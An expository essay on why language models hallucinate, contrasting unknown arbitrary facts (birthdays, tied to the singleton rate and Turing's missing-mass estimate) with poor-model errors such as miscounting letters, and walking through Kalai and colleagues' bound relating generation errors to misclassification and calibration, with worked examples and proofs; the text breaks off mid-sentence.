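# Two sources of language-model hallucination: facts seen only once, and answers from pattern instead of reasoning

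## Two wrong answers with different causes

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a well-known example, in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for filing legal research that contained invented court cases. Hallucinations can have different causes, as two questions illustrate: when is an obscure person's birthday, and how many r's are in "strawberry"?

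A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, profession or published work, so a human or a model can know it only from having come across the date somewhere. Counting the r's in "strawberry" needs no outside knowledge, because the word is in the question and spelling it out shows an r in third, eighth and ninth place. Most language models at the end of 2024 still answered "2", according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). By April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "strawberry" right but still found only two r's in "cranberry", which also has three, as a reporter noted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026).

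### How a language model arrives at an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that a token is a sequence of letters that appears often in text. It may be a whole word or part of one. Tokens are this size because single letters would require too many predictions per sentence, while a separate token for every word would give the model too many tokens to choose from. Only frequency determines how words are split, so tokens need not match syllables or prefixes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K.

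Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. It gives a text $t_1 t_2 \dots t_m$ the probability

$$p(t_1 t_2 \dots t_m) = p(t_1)\, p(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots p(t_m \mid t_1 \dots t_{m-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The same numbers can serve to predict what a person is about to type, or to generate new text by drawing one token after another. Kalai and Vempala show how far apart these uses are with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular shop last Tuesday. After "tuna", a phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" or "salad". A program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always state a falsehood, because nearly all of those lunches never took place.

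Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict a huge collection of text, token by token. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that no sentence in this text is labelled as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to train the model further. One aim of this stage is to reduce hallucinations. One way to do so is abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

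We also need the concept of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

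Suppose a model doesn't know a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but if the model has to write down a date and draws one according to those probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a base model that gave its likelier statements too much probability overall could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that calibration was visibly worse after post-training. Kalai and other theorists also use a weak form of calibration to prove lower limits on how often base models err.

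### Too little data, or the wrong kind of model

OpenAI compares the birthday problem to sorting photographs of pets. Given millions of pictures labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, no algorithm will learn to predict them, because a picture of a pet contains no information about the day it was born. Such facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule or pattern lets one work them out from other facts. An arbitrary-fact error is a false answer about such a fact when the training data did not supply it.

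Models can learn arbitrary facts. They seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, even though it can't be deduced from other facts, because so many texts repeat it. They have trouble with arbitrary facts that the training text mentions once or not at all, and a theorem relates the error rate of base models to the share of facts that occur exactly once.

The strawberry error, by contrast, is a poor-model error, because the model has the information but represents or computes the task badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, connect both kinds of error with established terms from learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from examples. Missing birthdays fall under estimation error, which arises because the learner has only a finite sample. Letter counting falls under approximation error, which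 arises because the chosen family of models does not fit the task. They illustrate approximation error with a straight line, which cannot separate the points inside a circle from the points outside it, however many points the learner is given. They attribute the misfit in letter counting to tokens.

The match with the textbook terms is slightly inexact. Kalai and colleagues also count a model as poor if its family could do the task well but training left it badly fitted, which is not strictly approximation error. The wider category is safer for letter counting because it leaves open how much of the error comes from the limits of the model family.

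The right remedy depends on the cause. A web search can supply a missing birthday, but according to the 2025 paper, it may not help with a miscounted letter. Spelling the word out can correct the count, but no similar exercise can produce a birthday the model doesn't know.

Hallucinations also have other causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the same work, Vempala adds questions that no program can answer in reasonable time. The 2025 paper also discusses prompts unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods the model learned from that text.

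Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether a miscount is a hallucination. In 2023 Kalai and Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the underlying rule. They found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, and noted that people often call such mistakes reasoning or arithmetic errors. Two years later, with more co-authors, they treated letter-counting errors as hallucinations. The broader usage seems better for most purposes, because a confidently stated "2" is plausible and false, and it misleads a user who doesn't check it in the same way a wrong date would.

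### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The terms come from work on tasks such as summarising, where the program works from a source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary puts the approval in 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic because it contradicts the article. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the hallucination is extrinsic because the article doesn't mention the trials. In this older sense, an extrinsic hallucination may be true.

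*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the scheme presupposes a single explicit source. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday supplies no source, so Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to language models in *HalluLens*. In their version, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definitions, but they also count contradictions of external reality as extrinsic. Under both definitions, a wrong birthday is extrinsic and a wrong letter count is intrinsic.

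Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks, after the 2024 Paris games, when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model names Tokyo. This answer is false but consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, although it is one under the definition at the start of this section. The two definitions agree when the training data contains only true statements, as the theorems assume, because the data then cannot support a false statement.

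The labels do not indicate the cause of a wrong answer. HalluLens, a set of tests for hallucination, includes two kinds of question that test for extrinsic hallucination. Some are about facts from Wikipedia, which most advanced models have presumably had in their training data, and Bang and colleagues attribute wrong answers there to modelling errors. Others are about things that do not exist, so the model has no knowledge to draw on and ought to abstain. A wrong answer to a question about the outside world can therefore come from either a modelling error or a lack of knowledge.

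"Intrinsic" is also commonly used to describe the model instead of the answer, as in "intrinsic limitation", which means a limitation that comes from how the model works. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) mean something similar in *Hallucination is Inevitable* when they call hallucination an "innate limitation" of language models. Their argument is about what computable models can and cannot do in general, and it applies whether or not an answer contradicts the prompt.

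Writers tend to apply both senses of "intrinsic" to the strawberry error. The answer "2" contradicts a word in the prompt, and the usual explanation is that the model receives tokens rather than letters. The Ebola summary, however, is an intrinsic hallucination with no obvious intrinsic limitation behind it, because nothing in the design of language models prevents them from copying the year 2019 from an article.

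Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Tokens evidently make letter counting harder, but not impossible.

### The birthday and the dissertation

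The 2025 paper opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3. On 11 May 2025, first author Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked the model for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Three attempts at one question are too few to measure anything, but they make a good example. The model gave a date each time, even though the prompt invited it to abstain. At most one of the three different dates can be correct, so readers can see that something is wrong without knowing the birthday. Such varied answers are more likely to come from a model that spreads its probability over many dates than from one that has learned a single wrong date from a faulty source. Newer models behave similarly. In November 2025 the same researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet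 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and all three made up an expansion. DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

In the other test in the 2025 paper, the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web. The correct answer is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001).

| Model | Title given | University and year given |
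|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

Invented references may have a different cause from wrong birthdays. Nobody could deduce a paper's title either, but academics advertise their work. Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that a publication usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page and curriculum vitae, so few publications should occur only once in the training text. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing references. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which would make at least some of these inventions poor-model errors.

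A dissertation fits that description quite well. ChatGPT's answer in particular looks more like partial recall than a blind guess, because it has the right university, a year that is off by one, and a title that shares "online" and "machine learning" with the real one. Settling the matter would require searching the training text for the title, which the test did not include. Writing out steps helped R1 count the D's correctly in a word it was given, but did not stop it from inventing a dissertation.

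## Why producing true statements is harder than recognising them

A wrong birthday and a wrong letter count have different causes, but one inequality sets a lower limit on how often a base model makes either kind of mistake. Kalai and colleagues proved it in their 2025 paper, and Nature published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026. Their argument is a reduction, meaning it relates the difficulty of one problem, writing true statements, to the difficulty of another, telling true statements from false ones. A model that writes only true statements must avoid every false one it could have written, so in a sense it has already told them apart. If telling them apart is hard, the model must therefore write some false statements.

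A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free training text. A correct theorem must therefore distinguish these models from the ones pretraining produces, and this theorem does so with a term for a weak form of calibration.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. For hallucinations, $E$ consists of all the plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood. The training examples come from a probability distribution $p$ that gives every error a probability of zero. The base model is a second distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

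$$\text{err} = \hat p(E).$$

The Is-It-Valid problem is to decide whether a given text is valid or an error. Each text has a 50% chance of being drawn from $p$, which produces only valid texts, and a 50% chance of being an error picked uniformly at random from $E$. Kalai and colleagues give "There are 2 D's in LADDER" as a valid example and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as an error, alongside valid and false sentences about the birthdays of invented people. Anyone who can spell can tell which sentences about letters are valid, but can't tell which birthdays are correct.

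Judging whether a statement is true is easier than pretraining in one respect, because a classifier can train on texts labelled as errors. Kalai and colleagues remark on OpenAI's website that telling true statements from false ones is doubly hard without such labels.

Any language model can be used to answer the quiz questions. The answer is "valid" if the model gives the text a probability greater than $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is the share of quiz questions this procedure gets wrong. Random guessing gives a rate of 1/2.

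### The bound

For every base model, and every training distribution free of errors,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 largely reflects the different scales of the two error rates. A classifier that has learned nothing is wrong half the time, but a language model that has also learned nothing may write falsehoods nearly all the time.

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is very small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If most plausible texts were valid, even a careless writer would often be right, and the bound would give no information.

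The last term measures miscalibration. Call the set of texts above the threshold $A$. Then

$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

which is the difference between how often the model writes texts from $A$ and how often such texts turn up in real writing. To estimate $\delta$, one can take a batch of training examples and a batch of the model's own output, and compare the shares that lie above the threshold. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker requirement than the weather forecaster's, because it involves only one threshold. A model that gives all texts the same probability has learned nothing about the language, yet its $\delta$ is zero, because no text exceeds the threshold.

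Chatbots answer questions, so Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the bound with prompts, where each prompt has its own valid responses and errors. The threshold becomes one divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by that same smallest number. A single true-or-false question in the collection makes the ratio at least 1 and the bound useless, so the bound works best on groups of similar questions with many possible wrong answers. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

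### The proof

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Let $B$ be the texts not in $A$, and let $D$ be the distribution of quiz questions. The classifier's two kinds of mistake are accepting errors in $A$ and rejecting valid texts in $B$.

Above the threshold, consider an error that the classifier accepts. It comes up in the quiz with probability $1/(2|E|)$, because half the questions are errors and all errors are equally likely. The model writes it with a probability greater than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Adding up all such errors gives

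$$\hat p(A \cap E) \ge 2D(A \cap E).$$

Below the threshold, the classifier rejects everything, so its mistakes are the valid texts in $B$. Since half the quiz consists of real text and real text is always valid, $2D(B \cap V) = p(B)$. The model and real writing differ by $\delta$ in how often they produce texts from $A$, so they differ by the same amount for $B$, and the model writes texts from $B$ with a probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. Few of those can be valid. There are at most $|V|$ valid texts in $B$, and the model gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$, which makes $|V|/|E|$ in total. The rest must be errors:

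$$\hat p(B \cap E) \ge 2D(B \cap V) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

Wrong birthdays come mostly from statements below the probability threshold. Real writing contains many statements that a model cannot tell from similar falsehoods, so the model gives all of them low probabilities. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as people do, but nearly all the ones it writes are false, because the false ones far outnumber the true ones.

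The proof doesn't depend on tokens, neural networks or writing one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues stress this because people sometimes blame hallucinations on awkward beginnings, such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which commit a model to giving a date it doesn't have. People also speak one word at a time. In their analysis, the errors come from fitting the distribution of language, although a particular model design can add more.

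### One unknown birthday

Suppose there is only one question, the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, and the model must answer with a date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so $|V| = 1$, $|E| = 364$ and the threshold is 1/364.

Since 1/365 is less than 1/364, every date falls below the threshold and the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the false dates, which make up half the quiz, and wrong about the true one, which makes up the other half. Hence $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No text lies above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The theorem gives

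$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 99.7253\%.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7260%, so here the bound is almost exact.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over texts $x$ drawn from $p$. The loss is high when the model gives low probability to texts that people write.

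Now take a finished model, multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a number $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The new loss is

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. Apart from the sign, that is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ will lower the loss, so training had not yet reached a minimum. Suppose, for example, that a model writes texts from $A$ 70% of the time, while only 60% of real texts belong there. The slope is 0.1, and the loss falls as $s$ decreases until, at about 0.64, the model's share is also 60%. Any type of model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$.

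Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and treat the probability of the most likely group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels would lower its loss. The claim that real base models come close to this state rests on the assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused.

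Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each question they drew 50 answers and compared the share of the most common one with how often it was correct. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, meaning the two figures roughly matched, and small models did about as well as large ones. Calibration was poor on mathematics when base models first wrote out their reasoning. The most common answer was then almost always right, but it came up much less often than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing.

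A small $\delta$ seems safer to assume for a short text, such as a date, than for a long one, such as a biography. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the average of $-\log \hat p$ on human text with the same average on text the model had written. For base models, the average was higher on the model's own text, and the gap grew as the text went on. The gap also shrank very slowly with scale. At one typical rate, reducing it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Both this gap and $\delta$ compare a model's own writing with human writing, but the gap doesn't measure $\delta$, which concerns how often $\hat p$ exceeds a single threshold and not its average logarithm.

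The argument applies only to training that minimises cross-entropy. Post-training often uses other objectives, and according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), it can harm calibration even when it improves accuracy.

### How a model can avoid the bound

A small invented world shows what happens to models that don't make mistakes. It has 1,000 people, whose birthdays come up equally often in writing. For each person, there is one true sentence about the date, 364 false ones, and one admitting that the writer doesn't know. The admission also counts as valid, but people never write it. There are therefore 2,000 valid sentences and 364,000 errors, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.0055. The training text covers 600 birthdays, and the table compares five models trained on it.

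| What the model writes | $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower limit on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 known dates, and a random date for each other person | 0.2 | 0 | 39.5% | 39.9% |
| The 600 known dates, and one fixed guess for each other person | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | none | about 39.9% |
| Only the 600 known dates | 0.2 | 0.4 | none | 0% |
| The 600 known dates, and "I don't know" for the others | 0.2 | 0.4 | none | 0% |
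| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0% |

The three models without errors can make no errors under the bound because their $\delta$ is large enough to cancel the rest of it. For instance, every sentence the reciting model writes is above the threshold, while only 60% of real sentences are.

Most people would want a model that gives the 600 dates it has and abstains on the others, but that model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. Calibration here means agreement with the training text, which contains no admissions of ignorance. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that in real text, few writers begin a sentence about a fact and then break off to say they don't know it.

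Pretraining favours the model that draws random dates. Each of the others gives a probability of zero to true sentences that will turn up in new text, which makes its loss infinite. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities also raise the loss. The argument depends on measuring the loss over everything people might write, because on the training examples alone, a model that recites them in the right proportions has the lowest possible loss.

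Hallucination is therefore not inevitable for language models in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so by the theorem it cannot be calibrated. Post-trained chatbots can also say "I don't know" instead of guessing. *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they didn't know when asked the question about Kalai's birthday in April 2026.

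A model can give up calibration and still hallucinate, as the model with fixed guesses shows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove this more generally in the setting of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data is all true, every false statement is outside it, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone won't prevent this. The proof assumes that true statements are very rare among possible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Those assumptions suit birthdays but not letter counts, because a model that has learned to spell can write new statements about letter counts that are true.

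As Das and Srivastava recount, a program that sees only valid examples of an unknown language cannot in general identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that it can eventually produce new strings that all belong to it. This seems to contradict the idea that generating is harder than recognising, but their program can keep to a safe part of the language and leave out the rest. Kalai and colleagues cite related work showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or leave out some valid ones. Calibration pushes a model away from leaving out valid strings.

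### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in training. Real training text contains many errors, and Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic. They expect models to make more errors when either assumption fails, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

The set of plausible texts is finite, mainly to keep the mathematics simple, and it excludes gibberish. A slightly modified version includes nonsense and counts it as error. Dividing all texts into valid ones and errors is more restrictive, because a biography with one wrong date counts as an error just as a wholly invented one does. The theorem also cannot handle questions whose meaning depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether a user who asks about phones means mobile phones or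 landlines.

The theorem doesn't require random facts, because $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can also be high when the model is poor or the task takes too much computation, such as decrypting a coded message. The LessWrong author, who had read only the abstract and introduction, doubted that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations. The author also worried that the reduction might be trivial, and the proof is indeed short. The misclassification rate is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a separate fact-checker might classify statements well while the model continues to write falsehoods.

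The more serious difficulty is that the bound is useful only if we can estimate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ without first measuring how often the model errs. For arbitrary facts, we can do this by counting the facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

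## What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times. It gives one person's birthday four times, another's three times, and three other people's once each. We can estimate the chance that the next mention will be about someone new, even without knowing who is missing from the text. We divide the number of people mentioned exactly once by the total number of mentions. Here that gives 3/10, so about 30% of further mentions should be about someone new.

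The missing mass is the probability that the next example concerns something absent from the sample so far. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953 in a paper about animal species. A naturalist who has caught ten animals faces the same problem when estimating the chance that the next one belongs to a new species.

To see why it works, set aside one of the ten mentions at random and look at the other nine. The person in the mention set aside is missing from the nine only if they are one of the three people mentioned once, which has a probability of 3/10. A mention picked at random from the sample is no different from a fresh one, so 3/10 estimates the chance that a tenth mention brings in someone new after nine. An eleventh mention is slightly less likely to do so, because ten mentions cover a little more than nine. The difference is small. If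 person $c$ accounts for a share $\mu(c)$ of all mentions and the sample has $N$ of them, then on average

$$\frac{\text{people mentioned once}}{N} = \sum_c \mu(c)\,(1-\mu(c))^{N-1}, \qquad \text{missing mass} = \sum_c \mu(c)\,(1-\mu(c))^{N},$$

and the two averages never differ by more than $1/N$.

The estimate from a single sample can still be far off by chance. Kalai and colleagues use a known guarantee that, with a probability of at least 99%, the estimate is within $1/N + 2.42\sqrt{\ln 400/N}$ of the true missing mass. For ten mentions this margin is greater than 1, so the guarantee rules out no possible value. For a million mentions it is about 0.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any number of people, no matter how unequal their fame is.

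### Counting people or counting mentions

In the example, three of the five people are singletons (60%), but they account for only three of the ten mentions (30%). The theorem about hallucinations uses the 30%, because its formal definition divides by the number of training examples. Informal summaries tend to blur this distinction. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A reader could easily take the first 20% to mean a share of the people whose birthdays appear.

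The two percentages can differ greatly in a large text. Kalai and Vempala argue that some facts appear only once even in a training text that covers much of the web, because minutes of public meetings and similar documents are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats, and because the people who assemble training data work to remove duplicates. They add that in many collections a few items are very common and most are rare, so a constant share of the items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

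Even when the share of items that appear only once stays constant, their share of all mentions can still fall as the text grows. Suppose the number of mentions a person gets is proportional to $1/i^2$, where $i$ is their rank in fame. A million mentions will then cover about 1,400 people, roughly half of whom appear once, so the singleton rate is about 0.07%. A hundred million mentions will cover about 14,000 people, and roughly half will still be singletons, but the singleton rate will be only about 0.007%. If mentions decline more slowly with rank, the singleton rate is higher and falls more slowly as the text grows. The size of the effect in real training data therefore depends on how unevenly mentions are distributed, which the theorem doesn't specify.

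### The arbitrary-facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues describe arbitrary facts with a simple model. A prompt $c$, such as a request for one person's birthday in a fixed format, appears with probability $\mu(c)$. Its correct answer $a_c$ is drawn uniformly at random from a set $R_c$ of possible answers, independently for each prompt. Whenever the prompt occurs in the training text, the response is $a_c$ with probability $\alpha_c$ and "I don't know" otherwise. Both responses are valid. The other answers in $R_c$ form the set of errors $E_c$, which contains 364 dates for a birthday.

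A prompt is a singleton if it occurs with an answer exactly once among the $N$ training examples. Occurrences with "I don't know" don't count. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration, as in the general bound. There is also an efficient training method that produces a model with $\delta = 0$ and, again with a probability of at least 99%,

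$$\text{err} \le \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}.$$

For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the lowest achievable error rate is very close to the singleton rate. The table shows how much data this requires if the singleton rate is 0.2 and each prompt has 364 wrong answers.

| Training examples | Lower bound, before subtracting $\delta$ | Upper bound for the best calibrated method |
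|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | none | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Below about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is negative and gives no information. Small datasets don't protect a model against hallucination; the bound is negative because of the term with $\ln N$, which the proof includes to allow for an unlucky sample. The examples here are mentions of birthdays, not tokens or web pages, so a training text must be very large before it contains a hundred million of them.

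The bound also gives no information when the singleton rate is zero. The rate is practically zero for the capitals of countries, which base models rarely get wrong. An obituary may be the only place that mentions a person's dates of birth and death, so the singleton rate for those facts can be higher. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of the posts about who ate what for lunch might occur exactly once. About half of what a calibrated model wrote on the subject would then be wrong.

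The theoretical model includes "I don't know" as an answer to account for training text in which writers admit ignorance. Enough of this text does teach a base model to abstain, but at the wrong times. Suppose writers who mention an obscure person's birthday give the date nine times in ten and otherwise say they don't know it. A calibrated language model will also give a date nine times in ten, even for a person it has never come across, because it copies how often writers abstain. What those writers don't know has no particular connection with what is missing from the model's training data.

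### Drawing the answers after training

The proof starts from the general bound. Each prompt has two valid responses, which gives the term $2/\min_c|E_c|$. The remaining step is to show that twice the misclassification rate, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is at least roughly the singleton rate.

The key step is to change the order of events. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, nothing the model learns can depend on it. The probabilities come out the same if we imagine that chance picks the birthday only after training has ended. By then the model is fixed, and so is the classifier built from it, which accepts some number $k$ of the 365 dates and rejects the others. When chance now picks the true date, the classifier rejects it with probability $(365-k)/365$. It accepts a randomly chosen wrong date with probability $k/365$. True and wrong dates each make up half of the quiz,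 so the expected misclassification rate for this person is

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{365-k}{365} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{k}{365} = \frac12.$$

$k$ cancels out, so the classifier does no better than a coin toss whether the model puts all its probability on 3 July or spreads it over the whole year.

People whose birthdays are missing account for a share of the answered questions equal to the missing mass. They therefore contribute about half the missing mass to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and doubling that contribution gives the missing mass. We can't observe the missing mass, but Turing's estimate lets us replace it with the singleton rate, which we can count in the training data.

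A lucky guess about one missing person's birthday has little effect on the overall error rate, because people who account for a large share of the questions are almost never missing from the training data. With a million examples, anyone expected to appear 20 times or more is almost certain to appear at least once. Each missing person therefore accounts for only a small share of the questions, and lucky and unlucky guesses average out. Turing's estimate doesn't account for abstentions, so Kalai and colleagues treat all the "I don't know" examples as repetitions of a single item, which changes the count of singletons by at most one.

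### Singletons are not the errors

Models do not necessarily get singletons wrong, although the abstract of the 2026 paper can give that impression by using "one-off details" as an example of facts that lead to unavoidable errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains the earlier theorem with the publication of *The Shining* in 1977, and concludes that models must learn such a fact through repetition because no rule determines the year.

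The training method that attains the theorems' upper bound on errors memorises every answer in the training text, including those that occur once. When a person's birthday is absent from the text, the resulting model answers "I don't know" as often as writers would and otherwise gives a random date. All its errors are therefore about people whose birthdays are absent. Answers that occur once matter only because their number indicates how many such errors to expect.

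In the previous section's invented world of 1,000 equally famous people, a text needs about 916 mentions to cover 600 of their birthdays. On average, about 367 of these people come up exactly once, so the singleton rate is 367/916, or 40%. This matches the 40% of birthdays that are missing. The calibrated model in that example was wrong 39.9% of the time, but it knew the birthdays of all 367 singletons, and its mistakes were about the 400 people the text never mentioned.

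A model that does not retain singletons makes more errors than the theorem requires, and we can estimate how many more by again setting one mention aside. Suppose that among a million mentions, 200,000 people appear once and 50,000 appear twice. If we set aside one mention at random, there is a 10% chance that its person appears exactly once in the rest, because the people mentioned twice account for 100,000 mentions. About 10% of future questions should therefore be about people seen once. A calibrated model that retains everything will be wrong about 20% of the time, and one that retains none of the singletons and guesses will be wrong about 30% of the time. Experiments are needed to determine how well real networks retain a fact seen once.

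Singletons don't cause the errors, so eliminating them wouldn't necessarily fix the errors. Copying the whole training text would make every fact appear at least twice and reduce the singleton rate to zero, but it would add no new birthdays, so the missing mass would stay the same. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws, so it doesn't apply to the copied text.

### The theorem of 2023

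Kalai and Vempala connected hallucination with Turing's estimate in their earlier paper, where they call singletons monofacts. In their setting, the model writes documents without prompts, and each document contains at most one arbitrary statement. Since there are no questions, the training text contains no replies of "I don't know".

In place of the random answers of the later model, they assume that true statements are rare and "regular". Regularity has two parts. After reading the training text, one must have no reason to think any unseen statement likelier to be true than another, and no reason to expect one to be more common than another. In the simplest form of their result, with a probability of at least 99%,

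$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|V|}{|E|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt N}.$$

$\text{Mis}$ is a stricter measure of miscalibration than $\delta$. It groups statements by the probability the model assigns them, averages their real frequencies within each group, and compares the result with the model's probabilities. Kalai and Vempala apply it to statements rather than tokens because token-level calibration reveals little about whether a model will state falsehoods. Old programs that predicted each word from the two before it, for example, were calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish.

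Their main result, Theorem 1, concerns an average over all the worlds compatible with the training text. Write $U$ for the set of unseen statements, $p(U)$ for the missing mass, and $n_O$ for the number of different facts the text contains. The amount by which the error rate falls short of $p(U) - \text{Mis}$, counted as zero when it doesn't fall short, is on average at most

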